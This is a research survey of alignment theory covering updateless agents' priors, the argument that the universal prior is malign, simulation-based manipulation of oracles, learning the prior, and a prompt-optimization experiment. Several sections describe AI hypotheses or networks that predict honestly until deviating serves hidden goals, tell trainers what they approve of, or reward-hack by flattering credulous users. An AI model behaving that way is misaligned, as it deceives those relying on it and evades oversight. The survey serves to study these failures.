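Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, explains why someone might want an agent to ignore a fact it has calculated. An agent that updates on such facts has a reason to restrict its own later choices. Before it knows the digit of pi, it cares about what happens if the digit is 1, but afterwards it no longer does. Because its goals change, the earlier agent would like to bind the later one to its plan. An agent with this incentive may rewrite itself, and its designer then can't rely on the safety properties of the original.

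An agent can handle observations by fixing a prior at the start and choosing a policy that takes the observations as input. Logical facts are harder to handle, because the agent must calculate what its prior implies, and those calculations may reveal the facts it was supposed to set aside.

Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior that avoids this problem. The prior should not start penalising worlds for violating facts that the agent discovers by thinking longer. It must still contain enough mathematics to predict the consequences of different policies, and the agent must be able to use the results of later computations. The prior can include some logical facts from the outset, since only facts learned later create a conflict between the earlier and the later agent.

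Logical inductors don't have this property. The price of "the digit is 1" may start at 50 cents, but it moves towards $0 or $1 as the traders get more computing time, even if nobody conditions the market on anything. Benson-Tilsen says these updates happen "behind the scenes". Once the prices reflect that the digit is 0, one can't get a reasonable answer about what the inductor would have believed if the calculation had come out as 1.

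The agent could write down the old price of 50 cents and keep using it. That is enough for the simple bet, but in a more complicated case the agent would also have to work out what would follow from the digit being 1. This takes more computing time, and with more time the prices also reflect the true digit. The agent could instead calculate a finite set of beliefs once, then use them to decide which computations to run next and what to do with the results. Benson-Tilsen calls these beliefs a "small" prior. It would probably be stable, but the designer could say little about the agent's behaviour except that it once seemed best to a reasoner with very limited knowledge. A small prior would be acceptable if designers understood it well enough, but at present they don't.

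A commenter on the post thinks the hidden updating is a problem even for an agent that only makes predictions. Some traders might have goals and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. One could then distrust a logical inductor's judgement at any finite time, even after it had run long enough to discover every logical fact we know. Benson-Tilsen also concedes that the search may be misguided, because what would follow from a false mathematical statement may depend partly on human judgement. In that case, no purely mathematical definition would single out the right thin prior.

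### Letting the prior change

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an updateless agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, in order to gain an advantage over rivals.

In one example, Alice and an opponent drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Alice loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash. Her opponent can predict her perfectly, so if she is committed to keeping going, the opponent swerves and she loses nothing. Then she sees the opponent keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents are crazy and never swerve. If she had given crazy opponents a probability p from the start, she would have expected to lose 10p by always keeping going, and 1 by swerving whenever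 the opponent keeps going. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if she thinks p should have been above 1/10.

A sane opponent who foresees this can keep going to make her consider that the opponent might be crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't, in general, both be safe from this kind of exploitation and follow the plan that is best under its revised prior. They prefer to follow the plan and accept some exploitation. They leave logical uncertainty to future work.

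Demski goes further and lets the prior follow the evidence with a delay. Under Eventual Learning, the agent acts at each time as an updateless agent would if its prior were the fully updated beliefs of some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. Suppose the agent uses in week t the beliefs it would have had in week t/10. If it calculates the digit of pi in week 10, it stops paying in week 100, after losing about $10,000. If the bets were on a new coin toss every week, it would not yet have updated on the latest toss and could still accept them. The example depends heavily on the chosen delay, and the principle permits any delay, including none.

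In the post, Demski imagines a Bayesian critic who argues that an updateless agent departs from what looks best now only when its prior contains a good reason to. The critic objects that Eventual Learning makes the agent ignore good reasons. Demski replies that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is right. Designers are still finding out what their own prior is, so they wouldn't want an AI to commit forever to their first guess. This reply is strong when the written prior is only an estimate, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose prior is the one the designer would endorse.

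The critic also objects that an agent with a changing prior would want to rewrite itself to stop its prior from changing. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent keep their properties over time. These results give the critic's view more support, but an agent with a broad and poorly chosen prior could still rewrite itself for bad reasons.

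Another approach is to treat the decision as a bargain between the hypotheses. In a simplified version of the weekly bet, the agent starts with $500 and the predictor comes five times. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases, it pays twice, because the product after two payments (20,500 × 300) is slightly larger than after three (30,500 × 200). It stops paying without having learned anything about the digit, because it has limited money to lose in the case where the payments bring no return.

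Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this into a definite rule. The agent starts with the policy an updating agent would follow, looks for policies that improve on it according to every hypothesis, and picks the one with the largest product of gains. The chosen policy can't do worse than the starting policy under any hypothesis, so Lizard World can't take over the agent's behaviour on Earth. But the bet on the digit offers no such improvement, because paying always costs $100 if the digit is 0. If that bet is considered alone, the agent refuses it, and it would refuse the same bet on an ordinary coin, which is the case updateless decision theory was meant to handle. The rule also fails if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy can then be an improvement under both, so every permitted product is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a policy that does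 better under the other hypotheses to the starting policy.

An agent can't stay perfectly faithful to its prior and also learn, so a reviewer of Demski's 2024 post proposes that it stay faithful about physics and learn about logic. Such an agent would pay in the bet on a coin but stop paying in the bet on pi once it had calculated the digit. The reviewer believes that something like Eventual Learning follows from a formal version of this idea, but leaves the proof to future work. Without a proof, it is doubtful that the proposal protects the agent from Lizard World, because whether Lizard World exists is a question of physics.

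## What goes wrong when the prior misses an anthropic update?

A designer who gives an AI a universal prior knows that a machine in the physical world will use it, but the prior doesn't take this into account. It weights streams of digits by the lengths of the programs that print them, so data that guide somebody's decisions get no more weight than equally simple data that nobody will ever see. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the result an inappropriate surprise. Under the universal prior, observations might as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so getting them from a robot's sensors is a surprising coincidence. It doesn't surprise the designer, because data can reach an AI only where somebody has built one.

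Leaving an anthropic update out of a prior lowers the weight of the true hypothesis. This would normally do a predictor little harm, since evidence would raise that weight. But Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some programs in the universal prior may contain intelligent agents who make the update themselves. Those programs could outweigh the true hypothesis and match its predictions until the agents chose to make a different one.

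### The cost of finding one camera

Suppose an AI has to predict the digits from a camera. One program could simulate the room, another Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points out that the largest simulation may have the shortest program. Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so a program that lists the state of each one needs at least about that many bits. The universe may have started in a much simpler state, and its laws may take only a few hundred bits to write down.

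The program must also specify which part of the universe to print and how to turn physical states into digits. It has to pick a place, a time and, if quantum mechanics splits the world into branches, a branch. By one informal estimate, all this takes more than 10,000 bits. Researchers call these instructions, which connect a simulated world to an agent's data, a bridge rule. A discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that reason about a world containing them, suggests that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

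A person would first narrow the search to streams that reasoners use for important decisions. Suppose programs can pick out any of 2^400 streams in our universe equally easily, and reasoners use 2^60 of them for such decisions. Picking our camera's stream from all 2^400 takes 400 bits, but picking it from the 2^60 takes only 60, so the anthropic update is worth 340 bits.

### How simulated agents could make the update

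Christiano starts from the fact that very simple rules can produce complicated worlds. Xu gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. If such a world runs long enough, intelligent life may evolve and spread through it. Its inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that programs containing them get a lot of weight in universal priors used elsewhere.

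Some of these agents may want to influence those other worlds. They would look for places in their own universe from which a short program might read a stream of digits, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals. They would then write copies of data there that reasoners elsewhere use for important decisions. If a copy matched our camera's record up to today, an AI that used the universal prior would take the agents' next digits as a prediction of what the camera will show. The agents could predict correctly for years, then deviate when a false prediction would serve their goals. Christiano calls a prior "malign" if programs like this control its important predictions.

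Xu argues that a program can predict well and then deviate without the extra bits that the grue hypothesis needed to specify its deviation. The program contains only a universe and a way of reading it, and the agents who evolve there decide when to deviate.

Xu puts the length of such a program at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The lower figures rely on a language in which the rules of the Game of Life take about 6 bytes, and on a guess that intelligent life could grow from a pattern in an 8-by-8 square. Nobody knows whether such a pattern exists. Xu compares these figures with the roughly one million bytes of data that an AI would have seen before an important decision, which shows that the agents' program could be much shorter than the data. The program for the real camera could be too, so we have to compare the two programs with each other.

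### A ledger with invented figures

The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison. The last column is for a program that contains no agents and makes the anthropic update directly, by searching possible worlds for data used in important decisions.

| Cost in bits | True hypothesis without the update | Simulated agents | Direct update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universe in which agents evolve | – | 120 | – |
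| A place to write that the program reads | – | 60 | – |
| The agents' decision to copy important data | – | 20 | – |
| A definition of "data used in important decisions" | – | – | 180 |
| Our universe | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Our camera | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | 560 | 540 |

The agents' program has to specify our universe as well as its own, but it still needs 140 fewer bits than the true hypothesis, because the update saves 340 bits and the agents add only 200. If the update saved just 100 bits, the agents' program would need 800 bits and the direct update 780, both more than the true hypothesis.

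With the figures in the table, however, the direct update beats the agents by 20 bits, or about a million to one, and the AI predicts well. The result now depends on whether defining "data used in important decisions" takes more bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants work out the definition themselves. If the definition took 220 bits instead of 180, the agents would win by 20.

All the programs predict the same digits until the agents deviate, so no evidence can change these odds beforehand. The usual limit on total log loss still applies. Without the direct update, the true hypothesis takes 700 bits, which limits the total loss to about 700 bits. An error made while the agents lead by 140 bits adds about 140 bits of loss, so the limit allows five such errors. Even one may be unacceptable if the AI is advising on something irreversible.

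### Can the agents control what the program prints?

One critic objected that the agents can't know which part of their universe the program prints, because the printed digits don't affect anything inside that universe. Suppose the program has 80 instructions that could each be "print 0", "print 1" or "print nothing". There are 3^80 combinations, so agents who had to guess every instruction would be right with a probability of about 2^(−127). That would raise the second entry in their column from 60 bits to 127.

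Christiano answered that the agents don't need to guess every instruction. They can write the same message in many places, such as the highest-energy events they can produce, enormous structures, or vast numbers of cameras, and some programs will read at least one copy. If a program reads the agents' 1s as 0s, its output won't match the AI's data, so it drops out without affecting the prediction. The true hypothesis also depends on a particular way of reading a universe, and whoever built our camera wasn't trying to make it easy for a short program to find. This is a good argument for the agents against the true hypothesis, but not against the direct update, which gets the same saving on the camera.

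The critic also doubted that rational agents would make the attempt. Christiano had suggested that a civilisation could use fewer resources on average by trying with a probability of only 1%, which lowers its weight by about 7 bits. The critic argued that if a pair of shoes isn't worth $100, a 1% chance of getting it isn't worth $1. But the agents' influence isn't proportional to their weight. If they have 1,000 times the weight of all other hypotheses combined, they determine 99.9% of the prediction, and with half that weight they would still determine 99.8%.

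The critic then estimated the penalty for each step. Each range is where the critic was 50% confident the estimate would end up after another hour of thought.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't yet started printing | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
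| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Direct update | 30 | 18–100 |

On these estimates, the direct update wins by 66 bits, or by 51 after the critic later lowered the third entry to 25. But the top of the range for the direct update is higher than the agents' total, so the critic's uncertainty is large enough to reverse the result.

Christiano found some of the numbers surprising, such as the 20 bits for the two decisions, which imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try. But he objected mainly to the comparison. A program that can search possible worlds for important data could instead search them for whatever signal a civilisation would find easiest to send on purpose, and he thought it extremely likely that such a signal would be easier to describe. The critic guessed that the two descriptions would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other.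 If the search for signals also took 30 bits and replaced the first three steps, the agents' total would fall to 50. The direct update would then need only 20 fewer bits.

### The lexical update

The agents may also be able to infer which universal machine their audience uses. If their universe has a short description on a machine V and a long one on most others, anyone whose prior gives the agents much weight is probably using V. The agents can then copy only the data that users of V rely on. Participants in the debate call this the lexical update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, so the update would save the agents 20 to 30 bits.

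With the invented numbers, saving 30 bits would reduce the bits the agents need to find our camera from 60 to 30, and their total from 560 to 530, which is 10 bits less than the direct update. A direct program could also restrict its search to users of V, but it would have to describe V in V's own language. The very short self-interpreters by Justine and Tromp take 170 and 232 bits, so for machines like theirs the description would take far more than the 30 bits it saved.

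One writer at first thought the lexical update would cancel out. Agents whose universe is simple on V would mainly want to influence other universes that are simple on V, and ours might be simple only on some other machine. Christiano replied that our AI uses V too, so the true hypothesis also has to describe our universe on V. The added complexity therefore applies to both hypotheses, while the update favours only the agents' one. The writer accepted this, but the size of the update still depends on a guess about how many civilisations use each machine.

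### Agents who can't compute the prior

Another sceptic pointed out that nobody can compute the exact universal prior, not even agents who live inside its programs. These agents can't simulate a world in which somebody uses it, so they can't look up what its users have seen. They could simulate worlds where people use practical approximations, but such an approximation would probably give little weight to anything as slow as a simulated universe. There may therefore be no prior that the agents can both study and influence.

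If an approximation did include them, they would still have trouble finding out how somebody was using it, because they would have to simulate a world that was simulating them. The copies of them in that simulation would run more slowly than they do, so the simulation would never catch up with the present.

Defenders of the argument reply that the agents can reason about other worlds without simulating them. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without building a copy of it, so rough knowledge of a selection process can be enough to influence it. Matching a camera's output digit by digit is much harder. Suppose the true laws predict every digit with certainty, but the agents' methods give each one a probability of only 99%. Over a million digits, their program would lose about 14,500 bits to the true hypothesis, far more than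 any lead in the ledger. The argument therefore seems to need agents who can reproduce our data almost exactly, at least if the true hypothesis predicts the data well.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth calls the AI's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. At first, he rejected Christiano's argument because a program for Adversaria also has to identify the right planet in Predictoria, so it didn't seem to make the description any shorter. He changed his mind after discussions with several other researchers. Adversaria's inhabitants would want to influence only decision-makers, so they would ignore lifeless planets, and a program that contained them would already include most of the information needed to locate the planet.

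Wei Dai argued that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the original. Wyeth denies that this would give Adversaria a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. A trillion is about 2^40, so if picking out one of a trillion simulations takes 40 more bits than picking out a lone simulation, each has about a trillionth of the lone simulation's weight, and all of them together have only the weight of that one.

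Wyeth also expects the danger to fade. A program for a simulation that somebody will interfere with must in effect specify when the interference happens, and few moments have short descriptions. At most about a billion moments can be described in fewer than 30 bits, which is one in a thousand if the record contains a trillion. The AI should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and that the fear of interference would be strongest around important moments. Dai had also suggested that Adversaria could restart its simulations from the latest point in Predictoria's real history, so that moments which passed safely would not count as evidence against interference.

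Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, and he lists eight requirements that make the argument for malignity doubtful. Adversaria has to be simple and have plenty of computing power. It has to evolve intelligent life without intelligence being written into its laws, and probably quite early, since a late time may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want to influence the same predictions. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria.

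Xu thinks that two of these requirements may be easy to meet. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late starting time need not take many bits. A hundred rivals could avoid conflict if each made the attempt with a probability of 1%, at a penalty of about 7 bits each.

An obstacle that most civilisations fail to overcome may add only a few bits to the agents' penalty. If each of the eight requirements ruled out nine civilisations in ten, together they would add about 27 bits. The true hypothesis in the ledger would still lose, because it trails the agents by 140 bits, but the direct update would be back in front. A requirement that no civilisation could meet would defeat the argument, and having to reproduce our data exactly may be such a requirement.

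### Does anyone know what the universal prior implies about observers?

Everyone in this debate is estimating the lengths of programs that nobody has written. A reviewer of Xu's essay complained that the argument depends on how many universes contain such agents and how many people use the universal prior, but that the essay and the counterarguments it considers contain no attempt to count either.

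The same difficulty affects a theory of anthropics that Dai proposed on a mailing list in the late 1990s. The theory uses the universal prior to assign a probability to being each possible observer, giving more weight to observers who are easier to locate. To calculate the weight of even one observer, we would need the shortest program that picks out that observer's experiences. We would also have to choose a universal machine, and a difference of a few hundred bits between machines could change which observers get most of the weight. Dai has since rejected the theory.

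So probably no one knows what the universal prior implies about observers. A designer can't establish whether the prior is malign or safe by adding up plausible numbers.

### An honest oracle

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. The simpler argument starts with a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly.

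Suppose a government asks such an oracle whether a treaty will turn out well. The oracle believes that distant civilisations are simulating 999 copies of it, each given the same question and the same evidence. The treaty will turn out badly in the real world but well in the simulations, because the simulators want governments to sign treaties of this kind. The oracle can't tell which copy it is, so it gives the treaty a 99.9% chance of success. If every copy gives this answer, 999 out of 1,000 are right, but the real government signs a disastrous treaty.

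An anthropic update misled this oracle. The government wants to know what the treaty will do in the world where signing it matters, but the oracle's probability is mostly about other worlds. The sceptic may be right that we should also take seriously the chance of being in a simulation, but that is a claim about what to believe and doesn't answer the government's question.

Kosoy makes a similar point in a review of Xu's essay, with a story about wizards who summon a godlike mind to save their world. The mind wonders why it is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid. It reasons that simulators would be interested in a being whose decisions matter, and concludes that somebody is simulating its point of view. A milkmaid in the same world would have much less reason to believe this. An AI and its user could therefore have the same evidence about physics and still disagree about whether they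 were in a simulation. In Kosoy's view, any powerful AI, including one based on neural networks or a speed prior, is at risk if it favours simple hypotheses about its own observations and can reason well enough about other universes.

### An inductor that expects to be part of the world

The obvious repair is to build the missing update into the AI. Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a "naturalised" inductor, which would estimate where in the universe a computation like itself is receiving data like its own. This would remove the agents' original advantage, because the true hypothesis would no longer have to distinguish the camera from every other physical process.

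But aliens could exploit such an inductor by running copies of it. They would guess the data it had received, feed that data to the copies, and follow it with digits of their own choosing. If they ran enough copies, most inductors with our AI's data would be theirs, so our AI would expect the aliens' digits next. A rule that ignored simulations might not help. Taylor suggests that aliens with many galaxies could build physical planets like Earth, which she calls zoos, and influence the people on them with tiny machines.

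One could weight each inductor by its influence on the universe. If the real Earth will affect a million units of resources and each of 999 zoos will affect one, the real Earth gets 99.9% of the weight. But the designer has to decide which resources matter before the AI has learned anything about the universe. If the aliens gave each zoo control of a worthless region that the designer's measure valued at a million units, the real Earth's share would fall to 0.1%. Taylor was pessimistic about finding the right measure in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

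Kosoy replied to Taylor that nobody needs to write this measure by hand. An agent with the right goals would already act mainly for the sake of the places where its actions had large effects. The difficulty is giving it those goals. If the AI learns them by predicting what a human teacher will do, anyone who can corrupt its predictions of the teacher can corrupt its goals.

### Limits on computation and unpredictable machines

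A speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs, would penalise a program that had to simulate a whole universe of zoos. Taylor doubts that this is enough, because a short and fast program could reason in general terms about the probability that Earth is a zoo. A commenter asked how such a program would know what the aliens were going to write without simulating them. The million-digit example supports this objection, since it suggests that vague reasoning would predict poorly. But the program could predict ordinary digits with ordinary physics and reason about aliens only for important decisions.

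Xu also describes an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs may be malign. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it, and restricting that search to fast programs might make it take longer. The search may therefore return a slower program that has spare time to pursue its own goals.

Xu also suggests choosing the universal machine at random, or basing the choice on very detailed historical records. Agents elsewhere would then struggle to predict which machine the AI was using, and couldn't concentrate on the people whose priors favoured them. By Xu's estimates, they would lose 20 to 30 bits, which could decide a close contest with a direct update. But they could still ignore data that nobody uses, which accounts for most of their saving in the ledger.

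### Giving the AI its own source code

In the discussion with Taylor, Kosoy suggested letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code using very few bits. A program could then include the instruction "find where this code is running, and print what it receives". Suppose referring to the code takes 10 bits, the rest of the instruction takes 50, and picking the right copy takes another 10. In the ledger, the true hypothesis would fall from 700 bits to 370, well below the agents' 530.

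But the agents could use the code too. If they ran it in a zoo, a program for their universe could find it with the same instruction, and if their universe were simpler than ours, that program might again be the shorter one. Kosoy therefore divides the problem into two tiers. First, a short instruction for finding the code would bring the true hypothesis to roughly the same weight as its malign rivals. Second, the AI would then need a safe way to act while unsure which hypothesis was right.

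One option is for the AI to hold back whenever plausible hypotheses disagree about something important. Christiano warns in the discussion of Xu's essay that this works only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones. A gap of 30 bits means odds of about a billion to one. If the AI ignores hypotheses with a probability of one in a billion, it may ignore the true one, but if it has to account for all of them, it may never find a plan that is acceptable under every one.

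Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the physical world and need no bridge rules. Kosoy says that malign hypotheses would still exist under this theory but would lose their astronomical advantage in complexity. Christiano agreed that this removes one of their advantages but didn't think it solved the problem, since they could still gain by concentrating on influential decisions.

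### Feedback and goals

John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's essay, argues that the agents' influence must eventually run out because total log loss is limited. This guarantee can fail if the world depends on the predictor's own output, as it does when people act on its predictions. Wentworth expects a good theory of agents embedded in their world to solve both problems.

Christiano replied that the agents could save their deviations for important decisions on which the AI will never get feedback. For example, a false prediction about an action that nobody takes may never be exposed. He agrees that malignness doesn't matter much if the AI gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from its mistakes. He also thinks malignness is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises when an AI is much weaker than the agents its prior describes, a situation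 designers should avoid for other reasons.

If there is no feedback, Christiano thinks the solution has to come from decision theory. The AI would judge each policy by its consequences across all the worlds it cares about, instead of first working out which world is producing its camera data. Malign hypotheses could then dominate its predictions about the camera without dominating its choices, because little of what it valued might be at stake in the worlds they describe. This wouldn't work if the AI had learned its goals by predicting a person's behaviour, since the malign hypotheses could corrupt those predictions. An AI that judges policies this way also depends on the written prior to decide how much each world counts, and the Lizard World example shows how badly that can go if the weights are wrong.

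## Can the prior be learned instead of written down?

The priors built into neural networks differ from what people believe, just as universal priors do. In 2020, Christiano argued in *Better priors as a safety problem* that designers should give the AI the right prior from the start instead of working around this difference. He proposed learning that prior from people's judgements. Nobody would have to write down a weight for every hypothesis, but people would have to judge the plausibility of large sets of claims, and a computer would have to search for the best set.

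### A better prior inside a worse one

A universal prior can include a program that describes the world directly, or one that itself acts as a prior over other programs. Christiano gives the example of a programming language in which one has to repeat every character ten times. A model of the world that takes 1,000 bits in an ordinary language takes 10,000 in this one. Suppose an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 300 bits in that language, and so 3,000 in the repetitive one. The interpreter can read the model in its short form, so the total is 4,000 bits. The indirect route needs 6,000 fewer bits than the direct one, so it gets nearly all the prior's weight.

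An interpreter is harmless, but Christiano expects the best inner priors to come from reasoners with goals. Like the simulated agents who steer predictions, these reasoners may predict well only while doing so serves their goals.

A more ordinary failure is that a neural network might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would approve, rather than the true one. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of Christiano's idea, explains that this policy may be simpler than answering truthfully because it deals only with what people can check. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that mistakes in the training data also favour it. If 100 out of 10,000 training answers are wrong, and a truthful network gives the true answer a probability of 99% each time, its log loss is about 808 bits. A network that predicts the trainers' mistakes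 exactly avoids that loss, so it is preferred unless the truthful one is at least 808 bits simpler.

Christiano argues that a poor prior may handicap some AIs more than others, depending on their goals. The handicap may be greatest on questions whose answers nobody can check, and an AI with simple goals may never need to answer those questions. He is unsure how serious this problem is in practice. His remedy is an outer prior so good, by the standards of our own considered beliefs, that no prior inside it could predictably do better.

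### Searching for background knowledge

Let D be a set of questions with known answers, such as old forecasts, and D* a set of new questions that matter to the designer. The usual method trains a network on D and applies it to D*, so the network's own prior determines how it generalises from one to the other. In Christiano's alternative, which he called learning the prior and Barnes calls imitative generalisation, people do the generalising, using a text Z of background knowledge.

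1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are before seeing the data, and a network learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People take a candidate text as true and estimate how likely each possible answer y to a question x is. A second network learns to imitate these estimates.
3. A search looks for the text with the highest score, which is log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the questions in D. When the search reaches unfamiliar kinds of text, people judge samples of them and the networks train again.
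4. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A third network learns from those answers and handles the rest.

Each network answers only questions like the ones it was trained on. Nobody has to read all of D, because people consider one question at a time and the search adds up the results. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains that in the ideal case the outcome is the same as if a person had started from their own prior and correctly updated it on all of D.

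### Two rules for recognising a husky

Barnes illustrates the method with people who know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have labelled photos, and every husky in the photos is standing on snow. Two rules fit equally well, that huskies are fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and that a husky is any photo with a lot of white in the bottom half. With invented figures for 100 photos of huskies, the scores in bits are:

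| | Wolf-like dog | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People's prior | 1 in 100 (−6.6) | 1 in a million (−19.9) |
| 100 labels, each given 95% | −7.4 | −7.4 |
| Score | −14.0 | −27.3 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 95% | 5% |

Both rules fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on people's sense of what a breed is. People prefer the wolf-like rule by 10,000 to one, or 13.3 bits. A network trained directly on the photos might have learned the white-pixel rule and failed on photos taken on grass.

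But this lead doesn't grow with the data. Suppose some huskies have unusual coats, so the wolf-like rule gives the correct label a probability of only 90%, while the white-pixel rule gives it 99%. The white-pixel rule then gains about 0.14 bits per photo and takes the lead after 97 photos. A better text could say that huskies look like wolves and that people usually photograph them on snow. This text would use the background as evidence without treating snow as part of the animal, but the search would have to find it.

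The method could repair several kinds of mis-specification at once. People's judgements replace weights that depended on a universal machine. People can also consider theorems they know, and the fact that somebody built the camera for a purpose, without anyone turning these into a formula. But the designer has to trust the people's judgement and the search, and knowledge that no candidate text can express gets no weight.

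### Judging a whole library at once

A useful Z might have to contain as much text as a library, which is more than anyone could read. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help a human judge use it, for example by debating its contents. To answer a question about one dog, the judge may need only a few passages. The prior term in the score is harder to evaluate, because it requires the probability that all of Z is true.

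Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) considers statements such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf". If each is 90% likely, both together are still about 90% likely, because if one is true, the other almost certainly is too. Adding an unrelated statement about tomatoes that is also 90% likely lowers the probability that all three are true to about 81%. People can work this out for a few sentences, but a neural network could generate a long series of sentences that shifts gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no clear point where one group of related claims ends and another begins.

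A mistake in this penalty can decide the outcome. If Z restates one 90% claim in 100 ways, the correct penalty is about 0.15 bits. A judge who treated the restatements as independent would subtract about 15 bits, which is more than the wolf-like rule's lead in the husky example.

Irving hoped that one could calculate the probability of a whole text from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a four-sided die. If the three claims are that the die shows "1 or 2", "1 or 3", and "1 or 4", then any two of them are true together with probability 25%, and so are all three. If the last claim is "2 or 3" instead, each pair still has a probability of 25%, but all three can't be true at once. A judge who saw only the probabilities of the pairs couldn't tell these cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

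Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, suggested letting two debaters repeatedly halve the text until they had narrowed their disagreement to a single sentence. Irving doubted that this would be enough, because the probability of that sentence may still depend on everything else in the text. Shah also suggested that a slightly wrong prior might not matter in practice. The earlier bound on posterior odds supports this if people misjudge every text by at most a small, known factor. But a search for the highest score will tend to find the texts whose plausibility people overrate the most. Irving thought an approximate rule might still be safe if designers understood how it failed and left enough margin, as engineers do for rounding errors in a computer, but nobody has worked out such a margin.

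### One best text, or many?

The search returns one text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this looks like picking the single most probable hypothesis, although Christiano and Barnes both say they want a full distribution. The difference matters even for the device that prints 1s and 0s. After five 1s, the first observer was only 78% sure of "always 1". If the search had to choose between the two hypotheses, it would return "always 1", which predicts another 1 with certainty. If the device then printed a 0, the log loss would be infinite.

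The text could instead give "always 1" a probability of 78%. Christiano intended Z to contain such statements, and the prior term then has to measure how far the stated probabilities depart from people's initial ones. Using probabilities avoids the false certainty, but people then have to judge distributions as well as claims.

### Competing with an ordinary network

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes doubts that a text could explain how proteins fold in a form people could use, and even a description of everything a vision network knows about images would be extremely long. A method that leaves out this knowledge would perform worse than ordinary training, and designers would be tempted to abandon the method.

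Barnes therefore considers making Z a neural network with notes that explain what its parts do. In the husky example, people could see whether the network identified huskies by detecting ears and fur or by detecting snow, and they would find a direct link from snow to huskies implausible. The search would adjust the network and the notes together. Christiano later moved in a similar direction, coming to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it was competing with. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal may then turn into interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned. Much of the difficulty would shift from writing down a prior to understanding one that a network has learned.

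Z could be an instruction to copy the answers of a large neural network, which would fit the data very well but explain nothing. People would have to give that instruction a low enough prior for a more informative text to beat it. In the AXRP interview, Barnes called this confusing but perhaps doable, and said none of the versions she and others had in mind seemed likely to work yet.

Even with a perfect Z, the last network would still have to be trained. Suppose it gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that no such answer appears in 10,000 training examples, and a 63% chance that at least one appears in the next 100,000 questions. Christiano accepts that the method guarantees only good average quality and needs some other protection against rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, is working on ways to estimate from the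 learned algorithm how often such failures happen, even when no sample contains one.

Shah adds that training a network to generalise as people do doesn't ensure that it will. The network might seek power and imitate people only while that was useful. A commenter on Christiano's proposal asked how networks whose own prior might be malign could learn a safe one, since whatever corrupted their predictions would also have a reason to corrupt the prior they were learning. Training on representative examples makes such corruption harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

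### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure. Biddulph and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. A commenter on their post noted that the work was similar to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on that method.

Biddulph and colleagues used a method in which one language model follows written instructions to do a task, and another reads the results and rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. The model's weights never change, so anything learned has to go into the text, as with Z. They chose three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about unfounded suspicions, and the reward encouraged the model to agree with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past. The method produced instructions to debunk the suspicions of users who consulted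 professionals and to confirm those of users who trusted AI advice blindly.

In all three tasks, most of the instructions that caused frequent cheating also described it openly. Models trained the usual way, by adjusting their weights to earn reward, mentioned similar cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the instructions that caused cheating. They report that cheating fell and that performance rose on the measure the designers cared about.

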